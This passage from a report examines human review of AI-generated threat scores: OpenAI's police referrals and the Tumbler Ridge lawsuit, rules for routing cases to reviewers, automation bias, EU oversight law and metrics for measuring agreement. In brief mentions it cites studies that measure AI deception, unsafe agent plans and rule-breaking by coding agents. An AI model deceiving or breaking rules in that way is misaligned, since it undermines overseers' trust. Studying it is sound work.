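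The province and the school board sued OpenAI on 21 September. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, the province claims that one call to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police could have prevented the attack. This is hard to prove, because it depends on what the police would have found and what they could lawfully have done eight months before the attack.

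*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) sets out British Columbia's legal claims against the company. The central claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case about a psychotherapist's duty to protect other people from a patient. No court has applied that duty to an AI company. Sharma, a commentator, researched the briefing with a model from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor.

Another claim is that OpenAI publicly promised to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. If a court accepts this, a company could become liable partly because it promised to review threats. Other services might then review threats more carefully or promise less review.

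OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss all the suits. Its lawyers argue that the US constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech, that the company had no duty to warn the police and that it is not a licensed psychotherapist. They also argue that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products does not apply. OpenAI had asked in September to have the case heard in British Columbia instead. The judge is due to hear that request on 17 December, along with a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to unseal the records.

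Canada has not settled its rules either. In April, the federal minister for artificial intelligence said Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing OpenAI's safety protocols and that all options were open. British Columbia also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology. The provincial government that filed the suit then lost an election. On 19 November, its departing attorney general called on the incoming premier to confirm he would continue the lawsuit and the push for new criminal law, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

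### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy told the Southport Inquiry that the company had improved its referral process since the attack. The flexible criteria in its April statement should make referrals easier. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter.

That is about two a day. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Staff have to make a harder judgement before they refer a violent message, because it is often only a hint of what someone might do, while an abusive image can itself be evidence of a crime.

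OpenAI claims that its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that the company has not published how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries they went to, or how many it made in earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot check the reported number of referrals.

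A count of referrals doesn't show how accurate they were. Three invented services could each report 200 referrals and perform very differently:

| Service | Real threats among its 200 referrals | Real threats it did not refer | Share of referrals that were real | Share of real threats referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 160 | 640 | 80% | 20% |
| C | 20 | 5 | 10% | 80% |

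Service B misses most of the dangerous people on its platform, and service C sends the police to nine harmless people for every dangerous one. A rising count would be just as hard to interpret, because the service might have more users, better detection, a lower threshold or more people planning violence.

OpenAI supports its claim with links to two news reports. One, as Rijo describes it, concerns a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing, over two months, plans to kill his young son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and ordered him to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

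The other report is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. This may be the same case as in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a man's arrest for threats against a former girlfriend. The summary says OpenAI's automated system reported him to the FBI and doesn't mention human reviewers. It may have omitted them, since under OpenAI's stated process staff should have assessed the case first.

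Both referrals may well have prevented serious harm, but the company chose these two examples from more than 200 cases, and they don't show how the rest turned out. An arrest also doesn't show whether the person would have carried out the threat, just as a high-risk prisoner's good behavior under close supervision doesn't show whether he would have hurt someone without it.

To estimate accuracy, OpenAI would need to learn what the police found in each case and follow up some of the cases its staff dismissed. The Southport Inquiry saw a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers had used AI tools, involving eleven models. For the cases that involved ChatGPT, OpenAI could check whether its systems had flagged the user, whether a person had reviewed the account and what they had decided. That would reveal some missed threats, but only among people who went on to attack and whose use of ChatGPT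 was later discovered.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

### What a lower threshold costs

A lower threshold would have been more likely to catch the Tumbler Ridge user, but it would also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone.

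Suppose a service refers its 200 most worrying users each quarter, and 40 of them are real threats. The next 800 users on its list look less dangerous, and only 20 of them are real threats. If the service refers all 1,000, it catches 60 real threats instead of 40, but false alarms rise from 160 to 940, which is 39 more for each additional threat caught.

Whether that is worth it depends on what the police do with a referral. To prevent a murder, 39 false alarms may be acceptable if an officer just makes a phone call and closes the file, but they could lead to injuries or deaths if armed officers break down doors. Police also have limited time. If they can investigate only 300 referrals a quarter and the service doesn't put the most urgent first, some of the original 40 threats may wait behind harmless cases. The police would then reach fewer dangerous people even though the service had a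 higher catch rate.

YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that it would be impractical to report every item of hate speech the company removes, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister questioned whether the police would feel overwhelmed. The testimony doesn't show how many false alarms a lower threshold for violent threats would cause, because most hate speech is not a plan to attack someone and YouTube has an interest in avoiding the extra work.

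A referral may also achieve little. Prevent, Britain's counter-terrorism programme, had received three referrals about the Southport killer before his attack. The inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped. A company that lowers its threshold therefore needs to know whether the authorities will act on the extra cases.

Some responses do less harm than a police visit when made by mistake, so a service can use them at a lower threshold. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and may pause an account after several such chats. If ChatGPT ends a novelist's chat by mistake, the novelist loses an afternoon's work. But a dangerous user may go elsewhere, where OpenAI's reviewers can't see the messages.

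### Alerts in schools

Schools have had similar problems with other kinds of detection software. The company Gaggle, for example, scans what pupils write on their school accounts, and its staff check flagged material before alerting a school. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle had sent more than 1,200 alerts to the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them groundless, including more than 200 triggered by homework.

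Even so, roughly 400 alerts concerned something that officials took seriously. That is a much higher share than in the example of a million conversations, where fewer than one flag in ten was real. The comparison is loose, because Gaggle also flags signs of self-harm and other problems that are more common than planned violence. The figures leave out messages Gaggle never flagged, so they don't show how many pupils in trouble it missed.

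When a school checks an alert, a teacher can look at the assignment and see that a violent sentence comes from an essay about a war novel. OpenAI's staff usually can't ask a teacher, and a user who writes "this is for a story" may not be telling the truth.

In October 2025, a camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, wrongly flagged a pupil's bag of crisps as a gun. According to the principal's letter to parents, the school district's security staff checked the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal, who reportedly did not know about the cancellation, contacted the police officer assigned to the school, who called for support. Officers handcuffed and searched the pupil before finding that he was unarmed.

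The reviewers caught the model's false alarm, but their correction did not reach the principal in time, so the pupil was still handcuffed. A study that recorded only the reviewers' decision would count this as a correct override, which is a success by the usual measures.

Information can also get lost when a company refers a case. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what his client had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had to judge half of a conversation, and a message such as "yes, tonight" could be threatening or harmless depending on what it answered.

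OpenAI's alerts to parents may have a similar weakness. Its software and reviewers look for signs of acute distress in teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. CNA mentions a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that parents often got an alert late or not at all when teen accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. That finding alone doesn't show whether the software missed the conversations, reviewers took too long or the company failed to send the alerts.

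### Scoring, threshold, authority and communication

These cases went wrong in different places, and a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing for another.

| Kind of error | What goes wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model or reviewer misjudges the danger | The camera system takes a bag of crisps for a gun | Better models, more evidence or better-trained reviewers |
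| Threshold | The judgement is sound, but the rule requires too much or too little before anyone acts | Possibly Tumbler Ridge, if "imminent" ruled out an attack months away | A different rule, tested on past cases |
| Authority | Someone with less knowledge of the case, or a different interest, overrules a sound recommendation | Alleged at Tumbler Ridge, and denied by OpenAI | A clear decision-maker and written reasons for refusing |
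| Communication | The right decision reaches the wrong people, arrives late or loses important facts | The cancelled alert in Baltimore County | Sending every correction to everyone who received the alert |

The same case can involve more than one of these errors. In Baltimore County, the camera system made a scoring error, the reviewers corrected it, and a communication error then undid the correction. A more accurate camera system would have prevented the incident, but the school would still have had no reliable way to call off the next false alarm.

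Authority errors are hard to recognise from outside, because a manager who overrules a reviewer may be right. Suppose reviewers at a service recommend 50 referrals and a lawyer rejects 20. The lawyer may be protecting 20 harmless people from a police visit, or protecting the company from bad publicity. To find out which, the service would have to record the reviewer's recommendation, the lawyer's decision and the reasons for each, then check what happened to all 50 people. If it keeps only the final decision, the 20 rejected cases will look the same as cases that no reviewer thought dangerous.

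## Which cases should a person review, and what should the reviewer see?

A person should review the cases where a mistake would do the most damage, and those where the model is likely to be wrong and the reviewer can find out. The second group is hard to identify. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that rules based on confidence did no better on average than always using the people or the model, whichever was more accurate. Their results also suggest that reviewers should form their own view before seeing the model's, because people who had a model's help corrected fewer of its mistakes.

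### Routing by score

The simplest rule is to have a person review scores near the threshold for action, where small errors matter most. A company that patches software flaws scored 7.0 or higher within a week might have an analyst check every flaw scored between 6.0 and 8.0. If a flaw deserves 9.1 and the model gives it 9.8, the company patches it within a week either way.

Reviewing only the scores in a band around the threshold misses large errors. Mixtral rated some young people as low risk when they were at very high risk of suicide, so their scores fell far below any such band. Security teams have the same problem, because a closed alert may get no further review. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* points out that an attack the model dismisses can then continue undetected.

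Google researchers tested several versions of this rule in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024). They used 50,000 English comments. The company's trained raters had already judged that 10,000 broke each of four policies (hate speech, violent extremism, harassment and election misinformation) and that another 10,000 were acceptable. The researchers asked two versions of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, to answer yes or no to whether a comment broke a policy. They used the probability of a "yes" as the score, so they could adapt one prompt to different jobs by moving the threshold.

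They describe five ways to combine the model with human raters. In the table, recall is the share of violations the model finds, and precision is the share of items it marks as violations that are actual violations. The ranges cover the results for the four policies.

| Pattern | What the model does | Result on the comments |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out harmless items | Clears items so that people never see them | Cleared 54.5–98.2% of harmless comments at about 99% recall |
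| Fast escalation | Triggers action on clear violations without waiting for a person | Found 48.8–99.7% of violations at about 95% precision |
| Autonomous rating | Decides every case | Agreed with the human raters on 90.1–98.2% of comments |
| Checking human ratings | Calls in more raters when it disagrees with the first one | Disagreed with 7.4% of human ratings |
| Assisting raters | Highlights words that may break a policy | Tested only in a live queue |

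The escalation results look better than they would in practice because half of the comments in each test broke the policy. At 95% precision, the model makes 19 correct escalations for each mistaken one. If only 10% of the comments in the queue broke the policy, there would be nine harmless comments for each violation instead of one, so the model would make nine mistaken escalations for every 19 correct ones, and precision would drop to about 68%.

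The researchers also ran the filter on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which proved unfounded. For 30 days, the model scored a random sample of 2,700 items that people also rated as usual, and its scores did not affect the outcomes. The researchers estimate that the model could have decided 41.5% of the queue without human review while still sending 95.1% of the violations to people.

In a queue of 1,000 such reports, about 100 would be violations. The model would clear 415 reports without human review, including about five violations. A service might accept missing those five if they were insults, but not if they were threats to kill.

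Thomas, Kelley and colleagues presented the work at a security conference in 2025, when PaLM 2 was already old, so a newer model could probably clear more reports at the same recall. Google's survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends a similar split, with models handling easy cases and people deciding hard ones, such as those that depend on culture or unclear intent. The survey covers other people's research, so it doesn't update the 41.5%. The split depends on recognising which cases are hard, and a model can classify a hard case as easy because it missed the difficult part.

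### Routing by confidence

Another rule sends reviewers the cases where the model is least sure. To find them, a company can ask the model how confident it is, run the same case many times and count how often the answer changes, or read the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. All three methods miss cases where the model is confident but wrong.

Farr, Talty and colleagues (2025) tried the third method in *Expert-in-the-Loop Systems*. GPT-4o judged whether each of 1,096 software functions contained a security weakness, and about one in ten did. The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the log probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. They then compared sending an expert the lowest-confidence functions with sending a random selection. The table shows F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

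| Share of functions sent to the expert | No examples in prompt: random | No examples: least confident | Ten examples in prompt: random | Ten examples: least confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 10% | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| 25% | 0.244 | 0.266 | 0.372 | 0.457 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 0.399 | 0.588 | 0.771 |
| 75% | 0.640 | 0.601 | 0.815 | 0.935 |

Without examples, GPT-4o did little better than guessing, and using its confidence to choose cases for review was no better than choosing them at random. With ten examples, choosing by confidence worked much better than chance, but only when the expert read a large share of the code. When the expert read 10% of it, the gain was 0.018.

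Farr and colleagues also simulated the expert, assuming that every function sent for review received the right answer, so their figures are an upper limit. Even under that assumption, someone would have to read 548 functions to reach 0.771.

In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had a model and 475 online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common one. The model was right 87.7% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

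On the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower, however, people were right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. Using human judgments for this group gave about 30 more correct answers overall and raised total accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked the cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain will probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

The rule would still have left more than half of the model's errors unreviewed. The model was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of them were in the low-confidence group.

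Shi and colleagues, who include one of the DeepMind researchers, ran a larger study with a less encouraging result. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items, including possible deception by an AI system and unsafe plans by AI agents. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and one of Anthropic's Sonnet models was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong. A perfect routing rule, which would send only those items to people, would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time.

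None of the practical rules came close on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and groups of raters. Even with the rule that did best on the test data for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of the people or the model alone, whichever did better.

The researchers chose tasks because they were difficult for models, and their raters were not specialists, so the result may be too pessimistic for a trained team with a routine queue. Still, a company shouldn't assume that routing cases by confidence will help. The method worked for Jain and colleagues because people did better than the model on the cases where its confidence was low. A company can check whether this is true of its own reviewers on a few hundred cases with known answers.

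### Routing by disagreement, by cost and at random

Cases can also go to a person when two models disagree, but this rule misses errors that both models make. People share fewer errors with a model than another model does. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between the Sonnet and Gemini models. A disagreement between a reviewer and a model may therefore be more informative than one between two models.

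Google's fourth pattern uses disagreements in this way. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues reviewed again 400 comments on which the model and the original rater disagreed. For hate speech, they sided with the model in 49% of cases and with the rater in 43%. For violent extremism, they sided with the model in only 34% and the rater in 50%, and the rest lacked context. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers were researchers, not trained raters. They still suggest that the model could find a good number of human mistakes. In one comment, for example, a rater seemed to have overlooked the number 88, a Nazi code.

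Disagreements can also cluster in one part of the queue. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026), three OpenAI models scored about 1,200 applications to a university research programme on a scale up to 18. On average, their scores differed by about two points or less for strong applications and by four or more for weak ones. GPT-4o gave weak applications higher scores than GPT-5.2 did, which probably explains part of the gap. A rule that sent cases to a person when the models disagreed would have selected mostly weak applications. In a threat queue, it might similarly select many vague, low-scoring cases.

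Cost offers a different basis for routing. Suppose a review costs $5 and a mistake would cost $50. If the reviewer catches every error, review pays when the chance of an error is above 10%. If the mistake would cost $50,000, it pays above 0.01%. Real reviewers miss some errors, so the rule needs their catch rate too:

review if *p* × *k* × *M* > *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the model's score is wrong, *k* the reviewer's catch rate, *M* the cost of the mistake and *R* the cost of the review. With a catch rate of 50%, the first threshold rises from 10% to 20%. The formula leaves out the harm a reviewer does by changing correct scores.

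Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a rule of this kind for moderating online content. They trained a small statistical program to predict when a language model's verdict was wrong. The program used the probabilities of the model's answers, the model's stated confidence and two flags the model could raise, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy.

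Of about 900 verdicts by GPT-4o mini, the program sent 148 to people for review, at a total cost of $38. The best simple confidence rule sent 331 and cost $132, more than the $127 it would have cost to review nothing. The gains were smaller on about 300 videos, and for some models there were none.

These costs don't apply to threats. Bachar and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr, measured the cost of a moderation mistake by the customers a platform loses, so a mistake was only about 1.6 times as expensive as a review. They also assumed that reviewers are always right. If a mistake could lead to a death, the same rule would send far more cases to reviewers.

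Separate flags for unclear policy and missing evidence are useful because the two problems call for different responses. If the policy is unclear, another reviewer may be just as unsure, so somebody has to clarify the rule. Bachar and colleagues send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers, but a senior reviewer with the same incomplete file can't do much more than a junior one. These cases should go to whoever can get the missing evidence.

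Choosing cases for review by expected damage fails when the damage estimate comes from the model's own score. If the model classifies a real threat as a joke, the expected damage looks small and nobody checks the case. A safer rule uses facts that the model didn't supply, such as whether the service has banned the user before or whether a vulnerable server holds medical records.

Random selection can find kinds of error that all the other rules miss, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of where the errors are. It finds very few rare threats, as the million conversations showed, and is mainly useful for measuring error rates. A company that can review 100 cases a day might give 80 places to cases near the threshold and those where an error would do the most harm, 15 to uncertain or disputed cases, and five to a random sample. These shares are a starting point, and the company should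 move places to the rules that find the most serious errors.

### Evidence before the score

A reviewer who sees the model's score first may anchor on it, so the screen can hide that score until the reviewer has entered their own. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to over-rely on an AI system's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. That research used other kinds of task, so a similar benefit for threat scores is likely but has not been measured. The extra step also takes time, which is another reason to send reviewers fewer cases.

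The strongest evidence that a model's suggestions make people worse at correcting its mistakes comes from Shi and colleagues. Panels without help were right on 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. When raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, this fell to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because the raters did better on items Sonnet got right. On detailed unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so differences between the groups of raters may explain some of the drop.

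Offering alternatives to the model's top-ranked answer didn't solve the problem. In a test about deception, when the top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. The raters didn't know which answer the model had ranked first, so the reasons given for the wrong answer may have been more persuasive than those for the right one.

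Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict can help. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance on the sentences where their model was unsure. People relied on the model too much when they saw its label, explanation and confidence. When they saw only search results and selected quotations, they did better if the model was right and no worse if it was wrong. With this help, the combined accuracy of people and model rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

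As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A company that tests a review screen in its first month should therefore test it again later.

Many security analysts already use language models in a way that fits these findings. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on sorting security alerts, cites a 2025 study in which analysts used the models mainly to understand alerts and less often to decide how to respond.

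### Item ratings and quotations

A total such as 14 out of 18 gives a reviewer little to check. If the screen also shows the separate ratings, the reviewer can find any that are wrong, and ordinary software can recalculate the total. Ratings are easier to check when the items describe behaviour a reader can observe. Aggarwal and colleagues replaced phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" with items such as whether the student had applied for competitive opportunities. The model's scores became more consistent, and the coordinator found them easier to verify. In threat assessment, "names a target" would be a better item than "seems hostile".

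Splitting a task into parts doesn't help much if the model fills in all the answers. In the second form of help that Shi and colleagues tested, a Gemini model divided each task into parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. On questions about world cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly approved its work. Across all tasks, panels with this help were right on 21.8% of the items that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% without help. A better design would leave the most important items blank until the reviewer has answered them.

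The university tool also had to support each rating with a quotation from the application. Aggarwal and colleagues call this the most valuable design choice for human review, because the coordinator could check a quotation instead of rereading the whole statement. They didn't formally test this claim or measure how well the tool's scores agreed with human scores.

The speed of the review is a reason for caution. The coordinator finished in about four hours. If she looked at all 1,200 applications, she spent an average of 12 seconds on each, which is enough time to check a quotation but not to read a statement of 500 to 2,000 words and notice what the model left out.

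In a two-week test of Google's fifth pattern, volunteers from among the company's raters saw text with the words the model considered relevant highlighted. Their recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11 compared with the previous two weeks, with no significant change in speed. But Thomas, Kelley and colleagues had no group working without highlights over the same period, so easier cases or growing experience could account for part of the gain. The volunteers may also have been the raters most likely to benefit.

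Quotations can also mislead. A model could quote "I'll kill him" and leave out the next line, "if he eats my leftovers again". The prompt should therefore ask for the strongest passage for the rating and the strongest against it. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly asked for positive and negative points. Because models can make up quotations, ordinary software should check that each one appears word for word in the file.

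Free-form explanations are riskier than quotations. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* reports the 2026 survey's finding that fluent writing makes moderators more likely to accept incorrect explanations. If the screen includes an explanation, it should appear only after the reviewer has seen the quotations and entered a rating.

### Records, second readers and overrides

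A reviewer should be able to open the original records, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County could, because a short text isn't always enough. When researchers rechecked 100 comments from Google's data that raters had found acceptable, they couldn't judge 15 of them without the surrounding page, which the original raters had been able to see. One of the 15 read "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", which could be a threat to an animal or advice about a video game.

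Reviewers need even more context to judge security alerts. A login from Romania at three in the morning could be an attack or an employee on holiday. In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe analysts who consider which systems matter most to the business, who uses them and what is happening in the wider world. Common security tools often don't connect this information.

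One paper proposes a language model that searches the logs and presents its evidence for the analyst to check. It reports from experience that an analyst with the relevant records can often tell what the attacker did, but that finding those records among millions can be overwhelming. This division of labour seems sensible, but the paper is mainly a plan with a preliminary case study, so it is not evidence that analysts would catch more attacks. If the model's search misses a record, the analyst may never know it exists, so analysts also need to be able to run their own searches.

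A second reader helps if the two people work independently. In Jain and colleagues' study of fact-checking, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of about five raters was right 80.6% of the time. Having five people read every case would be expensive. It would be cheaper to bring in a second person only when the first wants to move the model's score across the action threshold or when the possible damage is severe. This rule won't catch a wrong score that the first reviewer accepts, so the second person should also read some of the cases where the first reviewer and the model agreed.

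Recording why a model was overridden lets a company fix the cause of an error as well as the individual case. *Seek and You Shall SOC* (Xu, Gondal and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that looks for scams imitating its clients. Analysts keep a list of each client's real phone numbers and web addresses. If a model calls a text message genuine but the phone number isn't on the list, the list overrides the model, and the system records when and why. Xu and colleagues report much better scam detection with this method. The improvement probably comes from the lists, and the abstract doesn't separately report the effect of recording the reasons.

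Asking for a reason only when a reviewer disagrees could discourage overrides, since the reviewer could agree with one click but would have to write a paragraph to disagree. There seems to be no direct evidence on this for threat scores, but an easy fix is to require one sentence or a marked passage in both cases.

Reviewers also need the authority to escalate a case. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs claim that senior staff overruled reviewers who wanted to call the police, which OpenAI denies. There is little evidence from security teams, though *REFINE* cites interviews from 2019 in which analysts and their managers disagreed in ways that made the teams less effective. A company can let reviewers take urgent, reversible steps on their own, such as suspending an account for 24 hours, and require managers to write down their reasons when they refuse a more serious step.

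None of this works if reviewers have too many cases. Albanese and colleagues link burnout among security analysts to repeating the same procedure for large numbers of alerts, most of them false. *REFINE* claims, citing two studies, that overload directly lowers the quality of triage, the first sorting of alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) draws on 119 publications about AI tools for screening alerts and reducing fatigue.

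These works don't give a safe number of cases per day, so each company has to find its own. At three minutes each, the 1,095 flagged conversations in the earlier example would take one person about 55 hours, or seven working days. If only three people are on duty that day, they can't finish, so managers should decide which flags will wait. Otherwise the reviewers will read faster to try to get through them all.

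### What the law requires

EU law requires some of these design choices. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

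These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, such as certain kinds of policing and employment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

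Article 14 covers only some threat scores. The list of covered systems includes police tools that assess a person's risk of offending or of becoming a victim of crime, so a tool with VioGén's purpose would be on it if it counts as AI. Insider-risk scoring probably belongs there too, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The list doesn't mention scores for software flaws or a chat service's search for threats among its users. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

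Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Firing an employee because of an insider-risk score would almost certainly count. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Police work on crime falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

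Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human review satisfies Article 22 only if the oversight is meaningful and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Having somebody click "approve" isn't enough. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor of threat scores whose customers almost always follow them.

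In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do the oversight the policies require. He warns that these policies can make a faulty system look acceptable because a person seems to be in control. He proposes that agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

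Much of the evidence supports him. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review of automation bias that training and instructions do not prevent it, so making reviewers aware of the problem, as Article 14 is meant to do, may achieve little. The raters who worked with Sonnet's suggestions could reject them, but their panels were still right on only a fifth of the items the model got wrong. The Allegheny workers, however, had their own evidence and often made the right decision despite a wrong score. A company could comply fully with Article 14 and get good or bad results, depending on what its reviewers can see and how much time they have.

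### One case, from score to decision

The engineer from the start of this report is an invented example. She resigned on Monday and copied 40,000 files to a private drive on Tuesday night. Her employer makes pumps in an EU country. It uses a language model to rate four items from 0 to 3, software adds up the ratings, and the company opens an investigation when the total reaches 8.

The model's total is 7, which would not trigger any action by itself. The model also gives the same ratings in five repeated runs, so a rule based on confidence would not flag the case either. A person sees it only because the company reviews every departing employee who scores 4 or more. The company chose this rule because stolen designs would be expensive and hard to recover once the employee has gone.

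The reviewer first sees the activity log, the list of copied files and the date of the resignation, and rates the four items. Then the screen shows the model's ratings.

| Item | Model | Reviewer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount copied | 3 | 3 | 40,000 files in one night, compared with about 30 on a normal day |
| Sensitivity of the files | 0 | 3 | 39,880 photographs and 120 drawings of an unreleased pump |
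| Destination | 2 | 2 | A private drive |
| Timing | 2 | 2 | One day after she resigned |
| Total | 7 | 10 | |

The reviewer and the model differ on one item. The model supports its score of 0 by quoting a line from the file list that shows thousands of family photographs. The quotation is accurate, but it leaves out the drawings. The reviewer keeps her rating of 3 and marks the lines where the drawings appear.

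Because the reviewer's override moves the case across the threshold, a second reader rates the sensitivity of the files without seeing either earlier rating, and also chooses 3. The reviewer is authorized to open an investigation and suspend the engineer's access to the design server, and she does both that morning. She isn't authorized to call the police or withhold the engineer's pay, because those steps would seriously affect the engineer and an investigator has to hear the engineer's side first.

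The engineer explains that she copied her whole laptop to save the photographs and forgot about the drawings. The drive shows that nobody has opened the drawings since. She deletes them in front of the investigator, who closes the case and restores her access for the rest of her notice period.

The record contains both sets of ratings, the marked lines, the second reader's rating, the names and times, the engineer's explanation and the investigator's reasons. The company also rewords the scale's item on the sensitivity of the copied files, because the model had rated the typical file. Under the new wording, the model must rate the most sensitive file in the set. The company then runs the last six months of cases through the model again to find anyone the old wording missed.

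## How can one measure whether review catches errors?

To find out whether review catches errors, a company needs a sample of cases that somebody has scored without seeing the model's score or the reviewer's decision. It can then count the wrong scores that reviewers corrected and the right scores that they changed to wrong ones. Many companies instead measure how often reviewers agree with the model, which is easy to calculate but doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors.

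### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

A reviewer's rate of agreement with the model doesn't show whether the reviewer catches errors. If a model scores 1,000 messages and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who corrects exactly those 50 agrees with the model on 95% of the messages. A reviewer who accepts all 50 errors and changes 50 correct scores also agrees on 95%. Someone who approves everything without reading it agrees on 100%, as would a careful reviewer if the model made no mistakes.

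Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each category:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A reviewer who copies every score gets a 1, so kappa can't distinguish copying from independent agreement. It is more useful for comparing a model's scores with those of a person who hasn't seen them.

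Kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all cases fall into one category. In *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), a study of how QAnon beliefs damage relationships, a model and a human rater agreed on whether the writer expressed sadness for 90% of posts. But 96% of the posts expressed sadness, so chance alone would have produced agreement of about 86.5%, and kappa was 0.26. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators on rule-breaking by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files, but slightly below zero for two rare kinds of violation.

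Some researchers therefore prefer other measures. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa and reports raw agreement and two alternatives. One of them, PABAK, can be calculated for two categories by doubling the raw agreement and then subtracting 1.

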